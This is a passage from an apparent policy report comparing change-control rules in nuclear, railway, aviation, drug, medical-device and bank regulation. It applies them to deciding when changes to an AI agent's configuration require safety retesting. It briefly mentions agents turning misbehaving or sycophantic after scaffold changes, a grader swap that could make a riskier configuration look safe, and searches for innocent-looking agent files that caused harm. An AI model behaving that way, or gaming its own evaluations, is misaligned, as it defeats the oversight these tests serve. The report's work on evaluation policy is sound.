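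The widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches across. The staff calculated that it could carry the flow, and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. But the sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, so the temporary pipe had two bends, with the flexible bellows at either end. In a bent pipe, the pressure pushes the two ends along different lines, which tends to turn the pipe and forces the bellows sideways. Nobody calculated that force. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor, the pipe rested on scaffolding, and the staff tested it at a pressure below the level that would open the plant's safety valves.

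The pipe held for about two months, then gave way on June 1. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded and killed 28 people. The official court of inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, although engineers have since disputed what made it fail. The job of works engineer, the plant's senior mechanical engineer, was vacant when the staff designed the pipe, and nobody else on site was trained to spot the problem.

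The staff at Flixborough had checked the new pipe but not its effect on the bellows, which had worked safely for years under different forces. Under OSHA's test, a bent 20-inch pipe in place of a reactor is clearly not a replacement in kind, so someone would have had to write down why it was safe. The standard also has no exception for temporary changes. The standard could still have failed there, because the employer decides who authorizes a change, and a reviewer who knew nothing about bellows might have signed the form.

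### Nuclear plants may make changes that pass eight criteria

Reviewing every change in the same way would take up a great deal of a nuclear plant's time, so the US rule sorts changes by their effect. Each plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures, the accidents it must be able to withstand, and the calculations that show it can. The company that holds the license may change what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided that the change does not alter the technical specifications in its license or meet any of eight criteria. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, from the US government's online copy of federal regulations, gives the criteria in section 50.59. The company needs an amendment to its license before it makes any change that would:

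- increase the frequency of an accident in the report more than minimally
- increase the likelihood of a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally
- increase the consequences of such an accident more than minimally
- increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally
- make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report
- make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result from any in the report
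- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to show that the plant is safe

The regulation does not put a number on "minimal", but NEI 96-07, a guide from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives numbers that apply when a company can calculate the effect of a change. The NRC has endorsed the guide. An increase in an accident's calculated frequency is minimal if it is no more than 10%, or if the frequency stays below one in a million per year. An increase in the calculated likelihood of a malfunction is minimal if the likelihood no more than doubles. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Many evaluations rely on engineering judgment instead,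 because no calculation exists.

Some changes count as more than minimal regardless of the numbers. A letter about the draft rule from 1999, on the NRC's website, records the NRC staff's view that a change would be more than minimal if it invalidated requirements for redundancy, diversity or separation, which stop one fault from disabling every backup.

The guide's dose rule is one way to choose δ, the tolerated worsening in the first section's inequality. If U is the tested upper bound and L the red line, the rule sets

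δ = 0.1 × (L − U)

With a tested bound of 0.3% and a red line of 1%, a change could add 0.07 percentage points, which is a tenth of the remaining room. The next change could add only 0.063 points, a tenth of what is then left. After n such changes, the remaining room would be 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ points, so the total can approach the red line but never cross it.

The 10% rule for accident frequency gives no such protection. Section 50.59 treats changes that a company has already evaluated as part of the safety report, so each change can raise the baseline for the next. The regulation does not require the company to add up the increases. Ten successive increases of 10%, each minimal by itself, multiply the frequency by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

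The company itself decides whether a change needs an amendment. If it decides that none is needed, it must write an evaluation explaining why. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and send the NRC a brief description of each change, with a summary of the evaluation, at least every 24 months. A change may therefore have been in use for two years before an official reads about it. The section has no separate procedure for wrong decisions, but a company that makes a change without first getting a required amendment has broken the rule even if nothing went wrong in the plant, and the NRC can take enforcement action.

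### Railways use expert judgment on six criteria

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" change to a railway. The organization making the change, called the proposer, first considers whether it affects safety. If it does, and the member state has no rule of its own for what counts as significant, the proposer decides using expert judgment.

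The table applies the six criteria to an invented case in which a railway starts sending drivers notices of temporary speed limits on a tablet instead of on paper.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | A driver misses a speed limit and the train derails, unless automatic braking steps in |
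| Novelty | What is new to the railway sector or to this organization | Other railways use tablets, but this one never has |
| Complexity | How complex the change is | The notices now depend on software, a server and mobile coverage |
| Monitoring | Whether the proposer would be unable to monitor the change and intervene | The railway may not be able to tell that a tablet is showing an old notice |
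| Reversibility | Whether the proposer would be unable to go back | It can return to paper if it keeps the printing system |
| Additionality | The change together with recent safety-related changes not judged significant | Last year it also stopped phoning drivers about new limits |

The regulation gives no weights for its criteria, so two competent railways could reach different answers about the same tablet. It still makes sense to count what is new to the organization, because a railway's staff may not know how a system fails even if the rest of the industry does.

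Additionality is meant to catch large changes made in small steps. According to the regulation's preamble, the proposer should consider all the safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last full risk assessment, or since the regulation took effect if that is later. A company that applied the railway rule to the last section's assistant, which gained a browser, saved passwords and permission to make purchases, would have to consider all three additions together.

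If the proposer judges the change not significant, it must keep documents that justify the decision. It must still control the risks, according to *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS). If the change is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that the risks are acceptable. It may do so by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body, which can be a separate unit of the same company, must then assess the work. The proposer can reject that body's conclusions if it justifies doing so in writing.

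The regulation requires a second assessor to accept an earlier assessment, but only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the risk criteria are equivalent.

The proposer has an incentive to call a change not significant, since that avoids the independent assessment. Railways must audit how they apply the regulation and summarize their significance decisions in an annual safety report, and national authorities supervise them. But the regulation does not specify what happens after a wrong decision. The line between significant and non-significant changes is also still unclear after more than a decade. According to the Swedish Transport Agency's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a committee of EU member states backed a revision of the railway safety methods in June 2026, and the Commission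 told the committee that railways needed clearer definitions to separate the two.

### Aircraft makers and regulators check the original assumptions

US aviation law divides the decision between the manufacturer and the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.93 of eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to a certified design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major.

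According to the FAA, an aircraft's certificate holder must classify each change as minor or major. For a minor change, it can use an approval method the FAA accepts before submitting any data. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and certify compliance. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the purpose is to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, not to recertify the whole aircraft.

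In aviation, approval of a major engine change covers only the specific configuration that the applicant changed, unless the applicant lists other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them. For most types of aircraft, any voluntary design change that may increase noise counts as an "acoustical change", so manufacturers must consider noise even when a change is minor in every other respect.

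Section 21.101 separately determines whether a changed aircraft must meet today's safety requirements or may use older ones. If the FAA finds a change not significant, the manufacturer can generally rely on the older requirements. The FAA considers the change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" no longer hold.

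That last criterion covers kinds of change that nobody thought to list, but it is vague and depends on someone noticing that an assumption has failed. The FAA (2026) has published a rulemaking committee's recommendations, which include defining the phrase clearly. The rules do not specify a penalty for misclassifying a change. If an aircraft already carrying passengers turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the problem, and the certificate holder must submit any design changes the agency finds necessary.

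### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how an assumption can fail without the right people noticing. Boeing gave the plane larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, when the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

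Flight tests then showed a similar problem at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, dropping the g-force condition and letting the software move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS took its angle reading from a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could now trigger it in ordinary flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabilizer's position.

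Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would cause. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crews faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude while the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

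The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had been made more powerful, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel convened by the FAA also found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors and activate only once per event.

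Boeing had changed when the software could act and how strongly, which changed how much depended on the pilots' reactions. The nuclear rule covers assumptions about human reactions more directly than the aviation rule does. Section 50.59 counts assumed operator actions and response times as part of the procedures in a plant's safety report, so a company that alters them has to check the change against the eight criteria. The check would still fail if the engineers changing the software did not know what response time someone else had assumed.

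### What carries over to AI configurations

The question about assumptions, which is also in METR's template, is the easiest part of these rules to apply to AI. A developer can list the conditions its test result depends on, for example that the model read only what the user typed, that no run exceeded 50 steps, and that a person approved every payment. A product manager can compare a planned change with that list in a few minutes. If the change breaks a condition, the old result no longer covers the product, even if the effect later proves harmless.

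Three of the other safeguards also transfer well. Comparing a system with its last full assessment, as the railway rule does, prevents a series of small changes from escaping review. The nuclear criterion for a new type of accident covers the bookkeeping assistant that gains a payment tool. The criterion for methods of calculation is also relevant to scoring, because a developer could make a riskier configuration look safe by switching to a more lenient grader. Section 50.59 lets a company change its method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and a developer could adopt the same condition for its graders.

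The exception for replacements in kind transfers badly to language models, because they mostly lack the design specification it depends on. An engineer can list the pressure, temperature and material requirements for a pipe, but nobody can write a comparable list for a scaffold or a system prompt without knowing which features affect misbehavior. In Gringras's experiments, two scaffolds with the same name had very different effects, and so did two wordings of the same review step. The exception might still work for a change that leaves the model's input, permissions and serving unchanged, such as a new color scheme.

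The aviation rule's focus on the "areas affected by the change" has the same weakness. A new seat doesn't alter the landing gear, so a manufacturer can reasonably skip reviewing the landing gear. In a language model, all the text in the context can influence every later output, so a developer can't assume that a new calendar tool won't affect the model's refusals.

Engineers also know many of the ways their systems fail, and can calculate how often. The railway regulation defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Showing that by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers can instead combine the known failure rates of parts with knowledge of how the parts interact. Nobody can calculate a model's misbehavior rate from its weights in this way, and the list of possible misbehaviors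 is incomplete, as OpenAI found when its long-running model did things that the company's tests had not covered. A written argument that a change is minimal is therefore much weaker evidence for a model than for a reactor.

AI developers, however, can run a new configuration thousands of times on simulated tasks before any customer uses it, whereas a nuclear plant cannot rehearse a real accident. They can also easily reverse many configuration changes, though they may not be able to undo an agent's payments or recover files it deleted. A rule for AI can therefore rely more on tests and less on written arguments than these four regimes do.

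These regimes also place the duty on an organization that the regulator can identify, such as a license holder or an employer. An airline cannot fit its aircraft with a new type of engine without an approved design, but a business can move a model to a third-party agent framework in an afternoon without telling anyone. The railway regulation comes closest to covering this situation, because it makes the proposer of a change responsible for risks its suppliers introduce and suggests using contracts to involve them. The business that switches frameworks would be the proposer, but it usually knows much less than the developer about how the model was tested.

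## How do regulators of medicines, medical devices and bank models sort changes in advance?

A business that moves a model to another agent framework usually knows too little to judge whether the move is safe. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and bank models face a similar problem with the companies they supervise, and they settle some of the questions in advance. US drug rules specify what notice and tests each kind of change requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. EU banking rules require a supervisor's approval when a change lowers a calculated figure by more than a fixed percentage.

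### Three levels of notice for drug changes

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company files an application that sets out the formula, manufacturing process, packaging and quality tests. After approval, it must notify the FDA of every change to these conditions beyond the variations the application allows. Section 314.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts changes into three levels by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Changes to a single product's packaging can fall into any of the three levels.

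| Potential for harm | Notice to the FDA | Example for a bottle of tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | In the next annual report | A bottle of a different shape that holds the same number of tablets |
| Moderate | At least 30 days before selling the changed product | A new closure system that does not affect the quality of the tablets |
| Substantial | FDA approval before selling the changed product | A switch from glass to plastic that may add impurities to the tablets |

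The company classifies the change itself, but the FDA can reclassify it. If the FDA replies within 30 days that a "moderate" change is major, the company may not sell the changed drug until the FDA approves the change.

The levels determine when the FDA learns of a manufacturing change, but the company must assess the effects of every change before selling the resulting product. Even a replacement machine of the same design goes into the annual report with the data from any tests, though a chemical plant could probably install one without review as a replacement in kind.

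The direction of a change also matters. A company that adds a quality test or strengthens a warning on the label can generally sell the changed product as soon as the FDA receives the notice. If it relaxes an acceptance criterion or drops a test to match an official drug standard, it has to wait 30 days. A weaker test counts as a change to the drug's approved conditions even if the drug itself stays the same.

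The FDA (2004) based these levels on section 506A of the US drug law, after proposing them in 1999 along with draft guidance on how to report each change. Much of the detail about testing comes from the agency's older SUPAC ("scale-up and post-approval changes") guidance, the first of which appeared in 1995 and covers ordinary tablets and capsules. Later FDA guidance overrides SUPAC on how much notice a change needs, but the SUPAC tests remain in use.

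SUPAC sets numerical limits for inactive ingredients. Magnesium stearate, for example, stops tablets from sticking to the machinery, but it repels water, so too much can slow the drug's release. Suppose the FDA has approved a 400 mg tablet that contains 4 mg of magnesium stearate.

| SUPAC level | New amount of magnesium stearate | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 5 mg | The usual quality tests, and long-term storage of one batch |
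| 2 | 2 to 6 mg | A comparison of how fast the old and new tablets dissolve, and three months of accelerated aging |
| 3 | Outside that range | A study in people that compares drug levels in the blood, and aging tests |

For drugs with a narrow gap between a helpful and a harmful dose, smaller changes count as level 3. The limits always apply to the total change from the original approved formula, so a company can't go from 4 mg to 5 mg as a level 1 change and then to 6 mg as another. The nuclear rule that allows an accident's frequency to rise by 10% at a time has no such fixed baseline, so repeated increases can add up.

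The dissolving test in level 2 also has a fixed standard. The laboratory measures what percentage of the drug has dissolved at several times, for the old tablet (R) and the new one (T), and calculates

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + average of (R − T)²))

Identical results give an f₂ of 100. A difference of 10 percentage points at every time point gives almost exactly 50, the lowest value the FDA treats as similar. In a level 3 study, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drug levels must normally lie between 80% and 125%. A small, noisy study produces a wide interval and fails, so the company can't pass just by finding no significant difference. Most of the comparisons in *DEPUTYBENCH* were too imprecise to meet such a standard.

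The valsartan recalls show that a change can be classified correctly and still cause harm. Around 2012 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai adopted a new process for making valsartan, a blood pressure drug. The process produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, but nobody noticed until 2018, when companies in many countries recalled their tablets. The change clearly counted as major under Section 314.70, whose examples include changes in synthesis that may affect impurities. But the routine purity tests did not cover NDMA. In a 2018 warning letter, the FDA faulted the company for failing to evaluate the effects of its new process. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer. Classifying a change correctly doesn't reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. Similarly,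 if a new tool leads a model to do something outside the developer's definition of misbehavior, a retest would miss it.

Section 314.70 also lets a drug company submit a protocol in advance that names a type of manufacturing change, the tests the company will run and the results it must achieve. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may need less notice. The agency has taken this idea further with medical devices.

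### When a changed device needs a new clearance

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a filing in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A manufacturer that later changes the device must file again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use.

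FDA guidance from 2017 addresses when a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a software change to a medical device. The manufacturer does not need one if the change only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the software to its cleared specification. It generally needs one if the change creates a new risk of significant harm without an effective safeguard, or could significantly affect how well the device performs its clinical task. The manufacturer decides which case applies and keeps its reasoning on file, so the FDA may not see it until an inspection.

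For each decision, the manufacturer must compare the device with the version in its most recent 510(k), so small changes since that filing count together, as they do under the railway rule. But each new clearance creates a new baseline, and other manufacturers can use that device as their own predicate. A device can therefore differ greatly from the first one in the chain even though each step was small.

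The best-known example is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared it without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after far more patients than expected needed another operation to replace it. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traced the hip's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices had performed badly and left the market. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, and had recommended replacing the system. The FDA has kept the system but tightened parts of it.

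Devices that use AI have the same problem. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had recently cleared and found that more than a third descended from devices that did not use AI. A chain of comparisons can therefore introduce a new technology, although the FDA can ask for extra performance data at any step.

### Authorizing device changes before they happen

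Ordinarily, a company that keeps retraining its AI software may have to file repeatedly with the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes that the manufacturer may make without another filing. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers can use these plans for devices that entered the market through any of the three main routes, including 510(k). The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025. Draft guidance from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*).

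A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it, and sets the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

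The FDA authorized Caption Health's Caption Guidance, an early device with such a plan, in February 2020, before Congress had written the plans into law. The software helps nurses and others without ultrasound training take images of the heart. It analyzes the images as they arrive and gives instructions for moving the probe. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and expert cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough to use. The images were good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 237 patients (98.8%) and the size of the right ventricle in 222 (92.5%).

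When the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, it created a new category for devices of this type, all of which must have a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and include the measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis for testing smaller changes.

Suppose Caption Health wanted to retrain the software on images from more patients. The steps below follow current regulatory guidance, but the pass marks are invented. In the description of modifications, the company would limit the change to improving how the software guides the same users in taking the same views of the heart. Adding help with liver scans would fall outside the plan because it would change what the device is for.

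In the modification protocol, the company would keep its test patients separate from its training patients. It might promise to release a new version only if at least 90% of that version's scans are usable for the right ventricle and it is no more than 3 percentage points worse than the old one in any patient group. The protocol would also cover how the company will roll out the update and inform users. In the impact assessment, the company would consider, for example, whether extra training on patients with obesity could make the guidance worse for thin patients, and how it would detect this.

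If the retrained software passes, the company can release it under the plan. If it fails, the company has to keep the old version or go back to the ordinary rules. The company and the FDA have to agree beforehand on what counts as a good result, but they don't have to predict the effect of retraining.

The law also helps prevent the accumulation of changes that was a problem in the 510(k) system. A manufacturer using another company's device as a predicate must compare its own with the version the FDA cleared, not one changed later under a plan, so pre-authorized changes can't become the basis for another device without a new review.

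This approach relies on the manufacturer to foresee the changes it will want and to test them honestly. The FDA may not review the results before an update reaches patients. Most plans are too recent to provide much evidence of how devices perform after several rounds of changes.

### Percentage cut-offs for bank models

European banks must hold capital against the chance that borrowers will not repay. With their supervisor's permission, banks can use their own models to estimate that risk. The models produce a total called risk-weighted exposure, and banks must hold a percentage of it as capital. Banks therefore have a reason to favor model changes that lower the total, because they can then hold less capital.

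Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), the more a change to a credit-risk model lowers a bank's risk-weighted exposures, the more closely the supervisor reviews it. Each model covers certain loans, such as the bank's mortgages.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted exposure falls by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by 1.5% for the whole bank | Get approval before using the changed model |
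| It falls by at least 5% for the loans the model covers, but stays below both limits above | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| It falls by less, or rises | Notify the supervisor afterward, at least once a year |

Suppose a bank has a total risk-weighted exposure of €100 billion, of which €6 billion comes from mortgages. If a change to the mortgage model cuts that figure to €5.4 billion, a 10% drop, the bank has to give two months' notice. A cut to €5 billion, a drop of almost 17%, needs approval. If business loans under another model account for €25 billion of the total, even an 8% drop there needs approval, because €2 billion is 2% of the bank's total.

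To measure the drop, the bank runs the old and new models on the same loans at the same date. This isolates the first bracket of the first section's decomposition, the effect of the new configuration on the old tasks. If an exact calculation is not feasible, the bank can use a representative sample. If a change's category is in doubt, the change goes into the highest one.

The regulation forbids a bank from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. Without this rule, a bank could make the mortgage change in two steps of 10% each, cutting the figure by 19% in total without ever reaching the numerical threshold for approval. In 2014 the Commission didn't define what counts as one change. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, proposed a definition in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026). Changes to the same model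 would count as one if the bank makes them at the same time or if they are of the same nature. A bank could still assess a change in parts if introducing it takes more than a year and the bank notifies its supervisor of the schedule.

The proposed definition leaves a gap. Two unrelated changes six months apart would count separately, and the bank would measure the second from the level the first had left. If each caused a 10% drop, the bank would have to notify the supervisor of both, but neither would need approval on the numbers alone.

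Besides the percentages, the regulation has always listed kinds of change that need approval whatever their effect on capital. From 2022 to 2024, most of the changes that needed approval were on this list. The EBA estimates that a rule based only on percentages would have removed the approval requirement for about 70% of them, which it considers too many. It also rejected lower percentages, because they would mostly have caught changes that did not deserve a supervisor's attention.

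The list required approval for so many changes that supervisors had little time for anything else. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years, during which they could not use improvements to models with known faults. Requiring a full review too often can therefore delay safety fixes. The EBA still refused to exempt changes that a supervisor had ordered, because its rules apply whatever the reason for a change.

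The EBA's proposal would shorten the list to changes that alter a model fundamentally. For example, a bank would need approval to replace a simple linear model with a neural network, even if the capital figure stayed the same. The EBA reasons that the effects of such a change may not appear until the economy reaches a different stage of the business cycle, such as a recession.

The proposal would also make banks report some changes that may not show up in the total. One rule covers changes to how a bank decides which borrowers have defaulted. The bank would count every borrower whose status changes, in either direction, and divide by the original number of defaults. If a bank has 1,000 defaults and a new definition adds 60 borrowers and removes 60 others, the number of defaults stays the same but the ratio is 12%. Each bank would set its own limit for this ratio, because the EBA found that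 banks' models and loans vary too much for a single figure.

The same method could help AI developers. An agent that misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 test episodes both before and after a change may be misbehaving on completely different tasks. Counting the tasks whose result changed would reveal this. But a model can behave differently on two attempts at the same task, so the developer would need repeated runs to separate real changes from chance.

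The proposal has a separate rule for using an approved model on new kinds of loans. The bank would need approval if it couldn't show that the data behind the model represent the new loans, or if those loans added 15% or more to the model's existing risk-weighted exposure. The EBA proposes the 15% threshold because it believes that the risk of poor performance grows with the size of the extension. This rule corresponds to the second bracket of the decomposition, the effect of new tasks, which a comparison on the old tasks can't measure.

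The EBA sent its proposal to the Commission on March 30, 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The proposal needs the Commission's endorsement to become law. In July the 2014 regulation was still in force, with the percentages unchanged. A separate regulation, adopted in 2025, covers banks' models for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices.

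### Letting a change start before the full review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is also reducing the delay before banks can use changed models. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, and banks' own requests triggered more than 90% of them. Under a reform that the ECB (2026) announced in March, from October 1, 2026 a bank can start using a materially changed model shortly after submitting a complete application, provided its internal control staff have first credibly confirmed that the model meets the rules.

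Until the ECB has investigated the model on site, the bank's risk weights can't fall below 98% of their current level. If the mortgage bank's new model cuts its figure from €6 billion to €5 billion, the bank can count only €120 million of the cut before the investigation. Extending a model to new loans brings no reduction until then. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases.

This reform separates the decision to start using a change from the decision to rely on it fully. An AI developer could do the same with a new payment tool, for example by capping each payment at $20 until the full retest is complete. The cap would limit the damage if the developer's guess about the misbehavior rate were wrong, just as the floor limits the damage if a bank's capital estimate is wrong.

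US bank supervisors use broader principles. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17 with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends managing models according to their risk, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. They will criticize a bank if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

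The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports. It therefore covers the model a large US bank uses to score loan applicants, but not a generative AI assistant that answers their emails. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

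### Which technique suits a rate that nobody can predict?

The drug levels rely on good predictions. Chemists have decades of evidence about how magnesium stearate affects a tablet, so SUPAC can set a threshold at 5 mg and specify a test for changes on each side of it. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of scaffolds or system prompts. In Gringras's experiments, rewording a reviewer's instructions barely affected one model and badly hurt another, though the edit would have looked minor to someone sorting changes by apparent size. Levels can still help a developer decide how much notice to give and which tests to prepare, especially when a change adds access to money or private data.

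Percentage cut-offs need only a measurement, but they are harder to apply to a misbehavior rate than to a bank's models. The bank's calculation is almost free of chance, because running two models on the same loans gives two definite totals. A misbehavior rate comes from counting rare events in a sample. If a model's rate is 0.3%, a 15% rise takes it to 0.345%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, a developer would need about 200,000 episodes in each configuration. A developer could more practically set its limit in percentage points, based on how far the model's rate is below the red line.

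The predetermined plan is the best fit. Before it has any test results, the developer writes down which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and which results would stop the launch. Because the pass mark is already set, a product team can't decide afterward that a doubling of the misbehavior rate is acceptable. The AI Act allows for such planned changes in high-risk systems, but it gives much less detail about the tests.

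All three techniques also rely on measures that stay the same from year to year. A laboratory can measure how fast a tablet dissolves with the same method in 2026 as in 1995. Caption Health's cardiologists could largely agree on whether an image was usable, and the human heart doesn't change between updates. Risk-weighted exposure follows a legal formula. That formula can change too, so the EBA's rules exclude changes in the total that come directly from new legislation.

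Misbehavior rates have no such anchor. If a developer replaces its grading model, the measured rate may double only because the new grader detects more misbehavior. Tests can also become unreliable when their questions appear in training data, and users may start giving the agent tasks that the old test set doesn't contain. If a plan sets a limit of "a rate below 0.5%" without fixing the grader and the tasks, that limit could mean something different by the time the developer uses the plan.

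The bank rule offers a partial remedy. A developer can run the old and new configurations side by side, on the same tasks and with the same grader, instead of comparing a new result with last year's. A stricter grader then affects both results. The developer has to keep the old configuration working, including its prompts, tools and serving software. This makes the comparison much more reliable, but it can't show whether either configuration is below a red line, because that depends on whether the grader's count is right.

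Side-by-side runs also can't help with changes that the plan leaves out. Caption Health decides when its software changes, and a hospital can't easily add a feature to it. But a language model's customers constantly add tools and switch frameworks, and the developer can only write a plan for changes it can foresee. For the rest, the developer needs another way to decide which changes are material.

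## Which configuration changes should count as material?

Changes not anticipated in any plan need a general rule. A change is material if relying on the old test result would require new evidence. Researchers and regulators have proposed that developers retest after every change, after changes judged material, at fixed intervals, or when a measured effect passes a cut-off.

### Retest after every change

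Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the complete agent whenever developers change the underlying model, the system instructions, the available tools or the orchestration logic (the code that decides which model or tool call comes next). They point out that developers already measure the complete agent's capabilities when a scaffold changes what a system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which any change to the agent's technical specifications or working environment could void a certificate issued by an outside body. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might void the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the whole application.

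The best argument for this rule is that developers don't have to predict which changes are harmless. The effect of a scaffold depends so much on the model that any list of harmless kinds of change will be wrong for some model. For example, Gringras found that the same map-reduce scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so. A developer also can't avoid a test by describing a change as small.

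The main objection is the amount of testing required. Suppose a product offers two system prompts, two context lengths, two reasoning levels, two frameworks, and a browser and a memory that users can switch on or off. These six settings make 2⁶ = 64 configurations. At 300 episodes each, testing them all would take 19,200 episodes, and a seventh two-way setting would double the number. The developer could instead test the starting configuration and each single change, seven tests in all, and add up the effects. This works only if the settings do not interact, and there is evidence that they do. When Nöther and colleagues searched for innocent-looking agent files that led to harm, most of their successes required changes to two or three files together.

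Large companies would find the rule even harder to follow. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. At the payments company Stripe, teams continuously create and edit their own agents, with access to more than a thousand skills and tools. Nobody could run a full retest each time one of those employees edits an agent. Hsu and colleagues propose testing the platform instead. The company sets limits in software on what any agent can do, attacks those limits to check that they hold, and lets every agent on the platform rely on the result. This handles changes to an agent's access well, but they acknowledge that it shows only that agents stay within their limits. An agent that does so may still mislead customers more often after an edit.

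The rule also treats correcting a typo in the system prompt the same as adding a payment tool. Requiring a full test before every change would delay safety fixes too, as European banks found when supervisors took years to approve repairs to faulty models.

### Retest when someone judges the change material

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes this approach because, according to its preamble, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Someone who knows the product can spend the testing budget on the payment tool and ignore the typo. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests to check that old abilities still work, whereas a change to the robot's body, its physical authority or the hazards around it may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

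*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a table to judge whether a change is material. For each test result, it lists the components the result depends on, such as the prompt, tools or memory, and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the size of the change and the strength of the dependence determine what happens to the result.

| How far the result depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
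|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Result invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

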